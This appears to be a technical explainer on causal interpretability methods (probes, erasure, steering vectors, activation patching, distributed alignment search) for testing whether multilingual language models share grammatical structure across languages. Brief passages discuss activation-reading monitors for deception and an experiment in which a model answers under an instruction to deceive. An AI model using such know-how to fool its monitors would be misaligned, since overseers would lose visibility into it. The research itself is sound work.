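# Causal tests of whether multilingual language models use the structure their languages share

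## Why readable shared structure may not be used

A multilingual language model is a single neural network trained on text in many languages, sometimes more than a hundred. Little of that text consists of translations, and mostly nothing marks which sentences mean the same thing. Skills learned in one language still carry over to others. Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, cite an experiment in which Shijie Wu and Mark Dredze transferred such a model from English to 38 languages on five tasks and reported good results.

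Languages may share structure inside a multilingual model, so that an English plural and a Spanish plural produce much the same pattern of numbers in the network. Researchers have repeatedly found such patterns, mostly by training small classifiers on the network's internal state. But these classifiers can't establish whether the model relies on the shared pattern when it writes Spanish, or contains the pattern but produces Spanish in some other way.

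### Activations, probes and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector of numbers: 768 of them in the standard version of BERT, an early and much-studied model from Google, and often several thousand in larger models. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other positions, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector; both add to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

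$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its part. This running vector is the *residual stream*, and its value at a given layer and position is an *activation*. From the final activations the model computes its output, a probability for each possible token.

Take the openings "The dog near the house" and "The dogs near the house", with their Spanish counterparts "El perro cerca de la casa" and "Los perros cerca de la casa". The verb has to match the subject: *is* or *are*, *está* or *están*. To find out whether the model's activations carry the subject's number, a researcher collects activations from many such sentences at one layer and one position, labels each one singular or plural, and fits a classifier. That classifier is a *probe*. In its usual linear form it computes

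$$p(\text{plural}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as the activation $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, $w$ is a *direction*, one line through the space of activations, and $w \cdot h$ measures how far along it an activation lies. Several directions together span a *subspace*. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. A property is *decodable* if a probe can read it from activations, whether or not the model itself makes any use of it.

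A researcher can fit the probe on English sentences only and run it unchanged on Spanish ones. English is then the *source language*, where the direction comes from, and Spanish is the *target language*, where the researcher measures its effect. If the probe still separates singular from plural, English and Spanish plurals lie on the same side of the same boundary. The result is meaningful because two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so if the model represented number independently in each language, an English probe should do little better than chance in Spanish. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) describes early results of this kind, including work from 2020 in which Ethan Chi and colleagues located grammatical relations in a subspace common to several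 languages.

The transfer shows how the activations are arranged, but not what later layers do with them. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this gap to the procedure itself, because the probe is trained separately on the model's activations and the model's own predictions are not used.

### Correlates, leftovers and unread directions

A probe can transfer well between languages and still read something that plays no part in the model's output. This can happen when the probe's direction tracks a correlate of the property instead of the property itself. For example, English and Spanish both form most plurals with *-s*, so a probe that detected a final *-s* would separate *dog* from *dogs* and *perro* from *perros*. It would transfer well between the two languages while measuring only spelling, and would fail on Italian, which changes the final vowel instead. *Beyond Decodability*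 (2026) raises the same concern about parts of speech, where a probe may detect which word it is given and get the category right as a by-product.

A probe can be highly accurate and still respond to a correlate of the property it is meant to measure. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with a short argument. Let $T$ be the property of interest and $N$ a correlate, each either 0 or 1. Compare a score $s_1 = T$ with a score $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Under $s_2$, every case with $T=1$ scores at least 1 and every case with $T=0$ scores at most $\alpha$, so both scores rank every $T=1$ case above every $T=0$ case. But only $s_2$ changes when $N$ changes and $T$ does not. Klein then measured the effect on probes that distinguish surgeons from nurses in English biographies, using training data in which occupation and gender went together. In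 the model Qwen2.5-7B, 65 probes were statistically indistinguishable from the best one in accuracy. Rewriting only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography shifted their occupation scores by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap between the two professions. The net shift mostly disappeared with balanced training data, which points to the probe's training set as the cause. Correlates can also carry over between languages, so a transfer test does not remove them.

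The information may also be left over from earlier layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes tends to stay there unless a later one cancels it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found an example in English BERT, which has 12 layers. The subject noun's number could be decoded almost perfectly at the noun's position in every layer, but erasing it there damaged the model's choice of verb form only up to layer 8. By then the information had reached the verb's position, mostly by way of other words in the sentence, so the model no longer needed what remained at the noun to choose the verb form.

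Something similar may explain a result in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). A probe of BERT's last layer could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Removing that information barely changed the model's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. When the word to be predicted was masked, as in BERT's training, the removal lowered accuracy by less than a point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model had processed phrase boundaries at an earlier stage, though this experiment alone does not prove it.

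Alternatively, later layers may not use the probe's direction at all. Suppose they select *está* or *están* according to $u \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and $u$ is some direction. Moving $h$ along the probe's direction $w$ will change the probe's output, but it affects the choice of verb only to the extent that $u$ and $w$ overlap, and not at all if they are perpendicular.

A network's representations can contain information that does not help with its task, partly because the word vectors it starts from already carry that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with singular subjects so that number could not help with the task. Probes still recovered subject number from the resulting sentence vectors 76 to 80 per cent of the time,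 against a chance level of 50. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When a companion experiment started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to about 67 to 70 per cent.

A recent experiment on a generative model gave a more mixed result. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B and broke the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active and often interpretable parts. They then removed groups of features while the model answered "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features prominent only in the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random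 features flipped 1 per cent. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but most of the effect came from other features.

A probe's poor performance can mislead as well. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. In its final layers, the count was over 90 per cent decodable from the patches that showed objects, yet copying those activations from one image to another changed nothing. Copying the same patches at middle layers, where probes did poorly, flipped the answer. A result from a small vision model is not a sound basis for conclusions about language, but it is a reason not to drop a layer from an experiment just because a probe found little there.

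### Use as a claim about output

A model *causally uses* a property if changing the property's value in an activation, and nothing else, would change the output as expected from the new value. Suppose we change plural to singular in the activation at some layer for the Spanish prompt with *los perros*, then run the remaining layers. If the model now gives *está* a higher probability than *están*, it was using number at that point. This conclusion applies only to that layer and position. In BERT, for example, the noun's effect disappears after layer 8.

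Removing a property should change a model's behaviour in the way the property predicts, because a general drop in performance may only show that the removal damaged the model. When Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical dependency labels from BERT, word prediction accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 7. But their method had taken out 738 of the 768 directions, and removing the same number at random lowered accuracy to 12 per cent. Their test on coarse part of speech was far more informative, since accuracy was 62 per cent after the targeted removal and 90 per cent after a random one. Lasri and colleagues make the useful suggestion of testing on a task that the model cannot do without the property. Choosing between *is* and *are* after a distant subject meets this requirement better than predicting words in general.

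### Four claims about sharing

Talk of "shared representations" often slides between four claims:

1. The property is decodable in both languages.
2. It lies in the same subspace in both.
3. The same components, meaning particular attention heads and MLPs, handle it in both.
4. An edit found in one language changes the output in the other.

A probe can read a feature as shared even when the model does not use it that way, sometimes within a single language. Lasri and colleagues fitted one probe to a mixture of English nouns and verbs, and it read number from both almost perfectly. Yet erasing the verbs' number directions from the nouns did not harm agreement, nor did the reverse, because BERT encoded number for the two in separate subspaces. If nouns carry number along a direction $a$ and verbs along a perpendicular direction $b$, a probe with weights $a + b$ reads both. A probe fitted to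 pooled English and Spanish sentences could likewise succeed without any shared subspace, so training in one language and testing in the other is the better experiment.

A subspace can also be only partly shared. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares 40 matched 310-million-parameter models and finds that adding a second training language changes where English concepts fall along the same contrasts of meaning, even after the models' representations are explicitly aligned.

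Two languages can also share a subspace without using the same components to write to it. One attention head might write "plural" into the residual stream for English subjects, while a different head writes it along the same direction for Spanish subjects. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) therefore treats shared circuitry as a separate question and divides it into two parts, since two languages may share the components that tie a prediction to the subject but not those that produce the verb ending.

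The effects of edits are the hardest to predict from the other results. Gonen and colleagues found that in mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, gender classifiers transfer between languages but gender removal does not. The evidence is more favourable for grammar. Boguraev and colleagues learned a single direction in one language and swapped its value between paired sentences in another. In tests that drew on fifteen languages and four models, this shifted the model's word preference far more than their controls did. This supports causal use of a common direction at the layer and position of the edit, though, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not show the whole mechanism on either side.

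### What depends on the answer

Most of what researchers know about the insides of language models comes from studying them in English. Belinkov noted in 2021 that the annotated datasets that probing depends on were often limited to English. How much of that knowledge holds in other languages depends on which of the four claims is true, and different applications need different claims to be true.

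A monitor that reads activations for signs of deception needs only a direction that remains decodable when the language changes, say from English to Swahili. It could work even if the model didn't use that direction, although Klein's results suggest checking what else it picks up. Debiasing requires more, because an edit found in English has to change what the model does in Swahili. Gonen and colleagues point out that such transfer would be most valuable for languages with little training data, where finding the direction afresh is difficult. A safety argument based on an account of how the model computes its answers requires the components themselves to be the same in both languages. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* lists safety-related behaviour among the things earlier work found partly shared, but that finding is too vague to justify any of these uses by itself.

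### Encoder models and generative models

Until about 2023, most experiments in this area used *encoder* models. The two standard ones are mBERT, with 110 million parameters, and XLM-R, a larger model from Facebook researchers. An encoder takes in a whole sentence at once and is trained to fill in masked words. It does not write running text. *Generative* models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the preceding ones. The four that Boguraev and colleagues tested are small by current standards: mGPT, trained on 61 languages; tiny-aya-base, trained on more than 70; and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, which handle many languages although they were trained on general web text.

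The move from encoders to generative models also changed what experiments could show about whether a model uses shared structure. With encoders, researchers often edited the activations and then ran another probe on the result, as Gonen and colleagues did for gender and profession. This measures what can still be decoded after the edit but doesn't measure the effect on the model's own predictions. Encoder studies could measure masked-word prediction, but that is a narrow behaviour. With a generative model, researchers can observe which verb form it writes, whether it refuses a request, and which language it answers in.

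## How directions are erased, added and swapped

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers edit an activation along it. They delete the activation's component in that direction, shift the activation along the direction, or replace the component with the matching one from another prompt. These edits differ in how the researcher finds the direction and how far the activation moves along it, and both affect how to interpret a change in the output.

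A toy model with three numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose that its activation at some layer is $b = (3,1,2)$ after *Los perros cerca de la casa* and $d = (-1,4,0)$ after *El perro cerca de la casa*. The plural prompt is the *base*, or recipient, whose run the researcher edits. The singular prompt is the *donor*. From English sentences, the researcher has found a direction for grammatical number, $a = (1,0,0)$, with plurals on the positive side. Without an edit, the model continues the base prompt with *están*.

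### Erasure

The simplest edit deletes the activation's component along $a$. For a direction of length 1,

$$h' = h - (a \cdot h)\,a$$

so $b$ becomes $(0,1,2)$. Everything perpendicular to $a$ stays as it was, and a probe that reads along $a$ now gets zero from every activation.

In a real model, a new probe trained after this edit often succeeds again, because several directions carry the property in part. *Iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, therefore repeats the step. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, gave the procedure:

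1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from every activation the components along the probe's weights. This projects the activations onto the probe's *nullspace*, the set of vectors to which it does not respond.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

The projections multiply into a single matrix $P$, which the researcher can apply to any activation. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on the vectors of English words that leaned most strongly towards *he* or *she*. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but after 35 rounds its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent. A neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85 per cent. This kind of erasure prevents only linear probes from detecting the property, and the later layers of a transformer are not linear, so they may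 still be able to use it.

INLP also removes many directions. If a property has 40 values, each round can remove 40 directions, and later rounds increasingly remove ones that have little to do with the property. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed *mean projection*, which computes a direction from the average activation of each class and removes it with one projection. On the same gender data, this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

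*LEACE* (2023) derived the smallest edit that does the job. The name stands for least-squares concept erasure, and the formula is

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, and $W$ is a matrix that rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, with $W^{+}$ undoing the rescaling. $P$ projects onto the part of the rescaled space that covaries with the labels. For a property with two values, the formula reduces to something easier to read. Write $\delta$ for the difference between the two class means and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the activations:

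$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction estimates how much of the property an activation contains, allowing for correlations between coordinates, and the edit subtracts that fraction of $\delta$. In the toy model, if the coordinates are uncorrelated and average zero, LEACE gives $(0,1,2)$, the same as plain removal. If the first coordinate averages 1 instead, LEACE gives $(1,1,2)$, because it sets that coordinate to its average rather than to zero.

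After this edit all classes have the same mean activation, and *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the class means are equal. The proof uses the fact that the usual loss functions are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the means are equal, the classifier gives the same output at each of them, and always guessing that output does at least as well. The guarantee covers only the data used to estimate the means and covariances. An edit fitted on English has no guarantee for Spanish, so researchers have to test whether grammatical number in Spanish survives it.

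### Amnesic probing

Researchers can test whether a model uses a component by erasing it and measuring the model's behaviour afterwards. If the model relied on number at this point, it should no longer favour *están* after the plural subject or *está* after *El perro*, and the relative probabilities it gives the two verbs should become similar on both prompts. That would show that the erased component was needed at that layer.

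Elazar and colleagues called this procedure *amnesic probing*. They compared each erasure with the removal of the same number of random directions. They also restored the correct labels by attaching a vector that encoded, for example, the word's part of speech to the edited activation and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage. For dependency labels, accuracy was originally 94 per cent and recovered only to 74, so INLP had removed other information as well.

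Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of these experiments on BERT with the gentler methods. The table shows word prediction accuracy (%) after each edit, with accuracy after the same number of random projections in brackets. The unedited model scored 94%.

| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Projections: INLP / the other two |
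|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 9 (5) | 79 (94) | 87 (94) | 779 / 41 |
| Fine part of speech | 15 (5) | 65 (94) | 71 (94) | 765 / 45 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73 (90) | 87 (94) | 90 (94) | 240 / 12 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random projections, so its results there don't show whether the model uses them. Mean projection and LEACE had a smaller effect that was specific to the property. Dependency labels seem to account for 7 to 15 points of word-prediction accuracy, rather than the 85 or so that INLP would suggest. Restoring the labels brought accuracy to about 97 per cent after mean projection or LEACE, compared with 87 per cent after INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection, which is simple and needs little computation but is sensitive to outliers, and adding LEACE if the checks raise doubts.

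The choice of erasure method can also change the layers at which a model appears to use a property. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment at each layer of BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions but still left part of speech partly readable, and it did the most damage at layer 6. The LEACE method removed only 17 dimensions, did little damage before layer 8, and did the most at layer 11.

A model might also rebuild a property that a researcher erases at only one layer. *Concept scrubbing* addresses this by fitting and applying LEACE at every layer in turn, each time on activations changed by the earlier edits. When *LEACE* scrubbed part of speech from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, higher than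 the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Removing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model perform that badly, so some of the increase probably came from a general breakdown of the model.

### Pushing to the other side

Deleting a property leaves an activation that is neither singular nor plural, and the grammar makes no clear prediction about what should follow. *AlterRep*, a method built on INLP, instead moves the activation to whichever side of the probes the researcher chooses. With probe directions $w_i$ of length 1, and $h^{N}$ for what INLP leaves after removing them all,

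$$h' = h^{N} + \alpha \sum_i s\,|w_i \cdot h|\,w_i$$

where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the chosen side and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The base activation has a component of 3 along $a$, so pushing it to the singular side with $\alpha = 1$ gives $(-3,1,2)$, its mirror image. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives back plain erasure. How far the activation moves depends on where it started, and one with almost no component along the probe's direction barely moves at all.

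*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with a study of sentences like "The skater that the officers love is happy". The verb *is* lies outside the relative clause, so it must agree with *skater*. A model that took the verb to be inside the clause would make it agree with *officers* and write *are*. The researchers found eight directions that separated words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They used only past-tense training sentences so that the directions would not pick up number from the verbs. Then they masked the verb in the test sentences, pushed its activation in BERT to the "inside" side with $\alpha = 4$, and measured the probability of the wrong verb form.

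The error probability started at 8 per cent and rose most at layer 7, by 14 points. Editing in the opposite direction lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room to improve. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, that opposite edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points. Editing made no significant difference in sentences where both nouns had the same number or there was no relative clause. Editing ten random subspaces of the same size produced small changes that fitted none of the predictions. These results are better evidence that BERT uses the information than a drop in accuracy would be, because the edit produced the particular mistake that a misplaced clause boundary would cause.

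Probes could detect the clause boundary at every layer, but only edits in the middle layers, 5 to 8, had the predicted effect. Directions found from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a null result is harder to interpret than a positive one, because the method works with linear directions and the model's later computation is nonlinear.

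In *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023) applied AlterRep to multilingual models, with the language of the text as the property to change. On XLM-R, it took about 32 rounds of INLP to reduce a language classifier to chance accuracy, and by then the model produced gibberish. They therefore stopped at 4 rounds in their main experiment and accepted that some information about language remained.

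### Adding a direction

Addition needs no projection. The researcher averages the activations for plural subjects, averages those for singular subjects, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{\text{plural}} - \mu_{\text{singular}}, \qquad h' = h + c\,v$$

This *difference in means* requires no training, and the coefficient $c$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ is called a *steering vector* if it comes from examples of contrasting behaviour, such as refusing and complying, and a *language vector* if it comes from text in two languages.

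Suppose $v = a$ in the toy model. Adding $2v$ to the base gives $(5,1,2)$. The prompt was already plural, so a model that uses this direction should only assign *están* a higher probability. The informative experiment is to add $v$ to the singular prompt or subtract it from the plural one. Subtracting $4v$ from the base gives $(-1,1,2)$, whose first coordinate matches the donor's.

Unlike AlterRep, addition moves every activation by the same amount, regardless of its starting position, so the strength $c$ must be chosen carefully. A small $c$ may be too weak to make the model process a plural prompt as singular, and a large one may damage the output in ways unrelated to number. Researchers usually try a range of values and look for one that changes the intended behaviour while keeping the text fluent. Success shows that the later layers respond to $v$, but not that they depend on it, because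 addition leaves in place the information about number already in the model's activations.

### Copying whole activations

*Activation patching* takes the new value from another prompt and requires three runs. *PatchLens* (2026) explains them with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its activations, runs the Colosseum prompt for comparison, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by the stored one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried enough information to produce that answer in the new prompt. Researchers repeat this over many layers and positions and plot where the answer changes.

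Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list *interchange intervention*, *causal tracing* and *resample ablation* among the other names for activation patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, favour the technique because it sets each component to a value the model really produces for some input, whereas adding noise or setting an activation to zero may not. However, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of altering the prompt and scoring the output could lead to different interpretations.

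In the toy model, a full patch replaces $b$ with $d = (-1,4,0)$. If the model then writes *está*, something in that activation determines the verb, but it may not be the direction $a$, because the second and third coordinates changed too. Patches between languages are even harder to interpret, since an activation copied from "The dog near the house" may encode English as well as the singular, and the model may write *is*.

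### Swapping a subspace

A subspace swap copies only the donor's component along the chosen direction:

$$h' = b + (a \cdot d - a \cdot b)\,a$$

In the example, $a \cdot d = -1$ and $a \cdot b = 3$, so the base moves by $-4$ along $a$ and becomes $(-1,1,2)$. It now has the donor's number and keeps everything else. To swap several directions at once, the researcher rotates both activations so that the directions line up with coordinate axes, replaces the base's values on those axes with the donor's, and rotates the base back.

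The direction can come from a probe or a difference in means. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, learns it from the model's output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, freeze the model, start from a random rotation and adjust it by gradient descent until swaps change the answer as intended. For one direction, the quantity to minimise is

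$$-\sum_{(b,d)} \log p_{a}(y_d \mid b, d)$$

where $y_d$ is the donor's correct continuation, *está* in the example, and $p_a$ is the model's probability after a swap along $a$. The researchers score the result by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the output is what the hypothesis predicts.

One of their tests used a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects either both matched or both differed. The natural hypothesis was that the network checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Searching over groups of individual neurons gave an accuracy of at most 60 per cent, while DAS found subspaces that reached 100 per cent. The network followed the hypothesis, but each neuron helped represent both results.

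A second test shows that a perfect score can lead to the wrong conclusion. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a subspace that seemed to store whether one word entails another, because swapping it always had the predicted effect. A further search split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words. The later layers could have computed the entailment from these identities.

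In the original version of DAS, the researcher must fix the size of the subspace in advance. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats DAS as activation patching in a transformed space, where the transformation can be any invertible function. Nonlinear versions can do better than rotations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports large improvements in locating variables from methods with nonlinear components.

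DAS has an advantage that its competitors lack, since it trains on the very outputs it is later scored on. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured how much this matters on 29 tasks in English grammar. Their score is the *log odds-ratio*,

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_d)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_d)}{p'(y_b)}\right)$$

with $p$ the probability before the swap and $p'$ the probability after it. If a model prefers *están* by 9 to 1 and a swap makes it prefer *está* by 9 to 1, the score is $\log 81$, about 4.4. In the largest model they scored, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS directions averaged 9.95, probe directions 3.42, differences in means 2.91 and random directions 0.01.

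Arora and colleagues then replaced the two correct verb forms with arbitrary words, *dog* and *give*. A model has no mechanism for choosing between these words according to the subject's number, yet DAS could often make it do so. After they subtracted the score on this control task, DAS's score fell to 2.48, below probes at 3.79 and differences in means at 2.85. A large effect from a DAS direction therefore means little until researchers compare it with the effect on arbitrary labels.

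### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder offers a ready-made stock of directions. It approximates an activation as

$$h \approx \beta + \sum_j f_j(h)\,u_j$$

where $\beta$ is a constant vector, each $u_j$ is a fixed direction and most of the strengths $f_j(h)$ are zero. A researcher can look for a feature that is active on plural subjects and set its strength to zero, raise it, or give it the donor's value. These are erasure, addition and swapping again, with directions learned without labels. If the plural feature had direction $(1,0,0)$ and strength 3, switching it off would again produce $(0,1,2)$.

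Sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than a learned rotation, but so far they have been less effective for changing the model's behaviour. Mueller and colleagues compared methods for locating the variables a model uses in its reasoning, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. On school science questions, swaps in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had the predicted effect 76 per cent of the time with DAS, averaged over layers, compared with 63 per cent for selected ordinary coordinates of the activation and 54 per cent for selected sparse autoencoder features. Over the whole benchmark, the features were no better than ordinary coordinates.

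### From one language to another

Any of these edits becomes a cross-lingual test if the researcher finds the direction in one language and applies it in another. The table shows what each edit would do to the Spanish base prompt and what result to expect if the model uses the English number direction when it writes Spanish.

| Edit | Fitted on English | Spanish activation | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
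| Erasure | Probe directions, or means and covariances | $(0,1,2)$ | *están* loses its advantage |
| Addition, strength 2 | Difference between plural and singular means | $(5,1,2)$ | *están* becomes more likely |
| AlterRep, $\alpha = 1$ | Probe directions | $(-3,1,2)$ | *está* overtakes *están* |
| Subspace swap | Probe, mean-difference or DAS direction | $(-1,1,2)$ | *está* overtakes *están* |
| Full patch | Nothing | $(-1,4,0)$ | *está* overtakes *están*, whether or not $a$ matters |

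The full patch becomes cross-lingual only when the donor prompt is in another language.

A constant offset between languages also affects the edits differently. Suppose every Spanish activation lay 10 units further along $a$ than its English counterpart, so that the base was at 13 and the donor at 9. A swap between the two Spanish prompts would still move the base by $-4$, because the offset cancels. Plain erasure would subtract 13, of which 10 units come from the language offset and not from number. AlterRep would move the base to $-13$, far from any real Spanish activation. LEACE avoids the problem only if the researcher replaces the English mean in its formula with the Spanish one. An edit fitted on English could therefore fail in Spanish even if both languages encoded number along the same direction.

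Boguraev and colleagues swapped activations between pairs of target-language sentences, so a constant offset would cancel in their tests. Because tokenizers split words differently across languages, the researchers matched positions by grammatical role and pooled the activations when a phrase had several tokens. They trained only on sentences that the model already completed correctly.

### Basic comparisons

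A cross-lingual effect is easier to judge when compared with the effect of the same direction in the language it came from. Boguraev and colleagues divide the transferred effect by the source-language effect, so that a direction which barely works in English does not count as failing to transfer. A comparison with a direction fitted in the target language is just as useful. If a Spanish direction can't change Spanish verbs either, the method has failed at that layer, and the failure of the English direction isn't evidence about whether the two languages share structure.

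The edit also needs to be compared with a random edit of the same size. For erasure, researchers usually match the number of dimensions removed, while for addition they match the length of the vector. A swap along one random direction changes as many dimensions as the real swap but hardly moves the activation. In 768 dimensions, it typically moves the activation by about 4 per cent of the distance between base and donor. This control is therefore easy to beat, as its score of 0.01 in *CausalGym* suggests. A fairer control would move the activation as far as the real swap does, but in a random direction.

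Random directions also can't rule out that the edit made the model generally worse or generally more inclined to say certain words. Boguraev and colleagues test for this by applying directions for number to pronoun gender and to questions, where they expect no effect. When Srinivasan and colleagues push an English sentence towards Spanish, they also track words from a third language. If Finnish words gained as much as Spanish ones, the edit would have weakened English without specifically promoting Spanish.

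## Four answers and what each predicts

Most researchers who edit activations across languages agree that languages share some structure inside multilingual models. They disagree about how much is shared, and about whether the shared structure is neutral between languages or leans towards English. Some also doubt that current edits can settle either question.

### Shared machinery

The main argument for shared machinery is efficiency. A model that writes plurals in 23 languages could learn one representation of "plural" and 23 ways to spell it, or it could learn 23 separate representations. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* that a single representation needs fewer parameters. The difference is larger for translation. If the model represents the concept BOOK independently of language, it needs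 one procedure per output language to turn concepts into words. If each concept is tied to the input language, the model needs a procedure for every ordered pair of languages, or 506 for 23 languages.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, turned these two possibilities into rival hypotheses. If concepts are independent of language, the activation for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ could have the form

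$$h(C,\ell) = z_C + z_\ell$$

where $z_C$ carries the concept, $z_\ell$ carries the language, and the two lie in perpendicular subspaces. An edit could then change one and leave the other alone. A less obvious prediction concerns the average over several languages, for example over *book*, *Buch* and *libro*:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(C,\ell_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

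If a model represents concepts separately from language, averaging one concept's activations across several languages should preserve the concept and blend only the language part. If the two were entangled, the average would be an incoherent mixture that the model should translate badly. When Dumas and colleagues patched such averages into translation prompts, the models translated better than with a single language's activation. The researchers tested simple concepts and note that a word like the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

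Experiments on grammar provide similar support. The swaps by Boguraev and colleagues transferred between languages. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found that a negation direction from one language can add or remove negation when the model translates from another. English *not*, French *ne … pas* and Vietnamese *không* look very different, so a direction that only tracked spelling should not have this effect.

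Brinkmann and colleagues also suggest why models trained mostly on English do so well in other languages. A model that learns one language thoroughly may form robust abstractions that it can reuse, whereas a model trained on balanced text may form separate abstractions for each language and never merge them. Their evidence only partly supports this hypothesis. They found about as much overlap in Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English, as in Aya 23, which was built for 23 languages. This suggests that sharing doesn't require balanced text, but not that balanced text hinders it.

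A model that reused everything for economy would make mistakes, because grammatical categories do not match one to one across languages. Finnish has many more cases than German, and nouns with the same meaning often have different genders in different languages. If economy explains sharing, models with fewer parameters should share more. Boguraev and colleagues expected this and did not find it, although their models ranged only from about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

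### Partial sharing

Gonen and colleagues explain why their gender classifiers transferred between languages when gender erasure did not. A classifier needs only one direction that predicts gender well in both languages. Erasure transfers only if the target language has no predictive directions of its own, because a new probe can use any that remain.

A toy model shows how far reading and control can come apart. Let the first coordinate carry number in both languages, the second only in English and the third only in Spanish. English plurals sit at $(2,1,0)$ and Spanish plurals at $(2,0,1)$, with singulars at the opposite points. The two number directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. Suppose that later layers choose the Spanish verb by a score of twice the first coordinate plus the third, so plurals score 5 and singulars −5. An English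 probe separates the Spanish examples perfectly. Edits to a Spanish plural do less well:

| Edit to a Spanish plural | Result with the English direction | Verb score | Verb score with the Spanish direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the plural–singular difference | $(-2,-2,1)$ | −3 | −5 |
| Swap with a Spanish singular | $(-1.2,-1.6,1)$ | −1.4 | −5 |
| Erase the direction | $(0.4,-0.8,1)$ | 1.8 | 0 |

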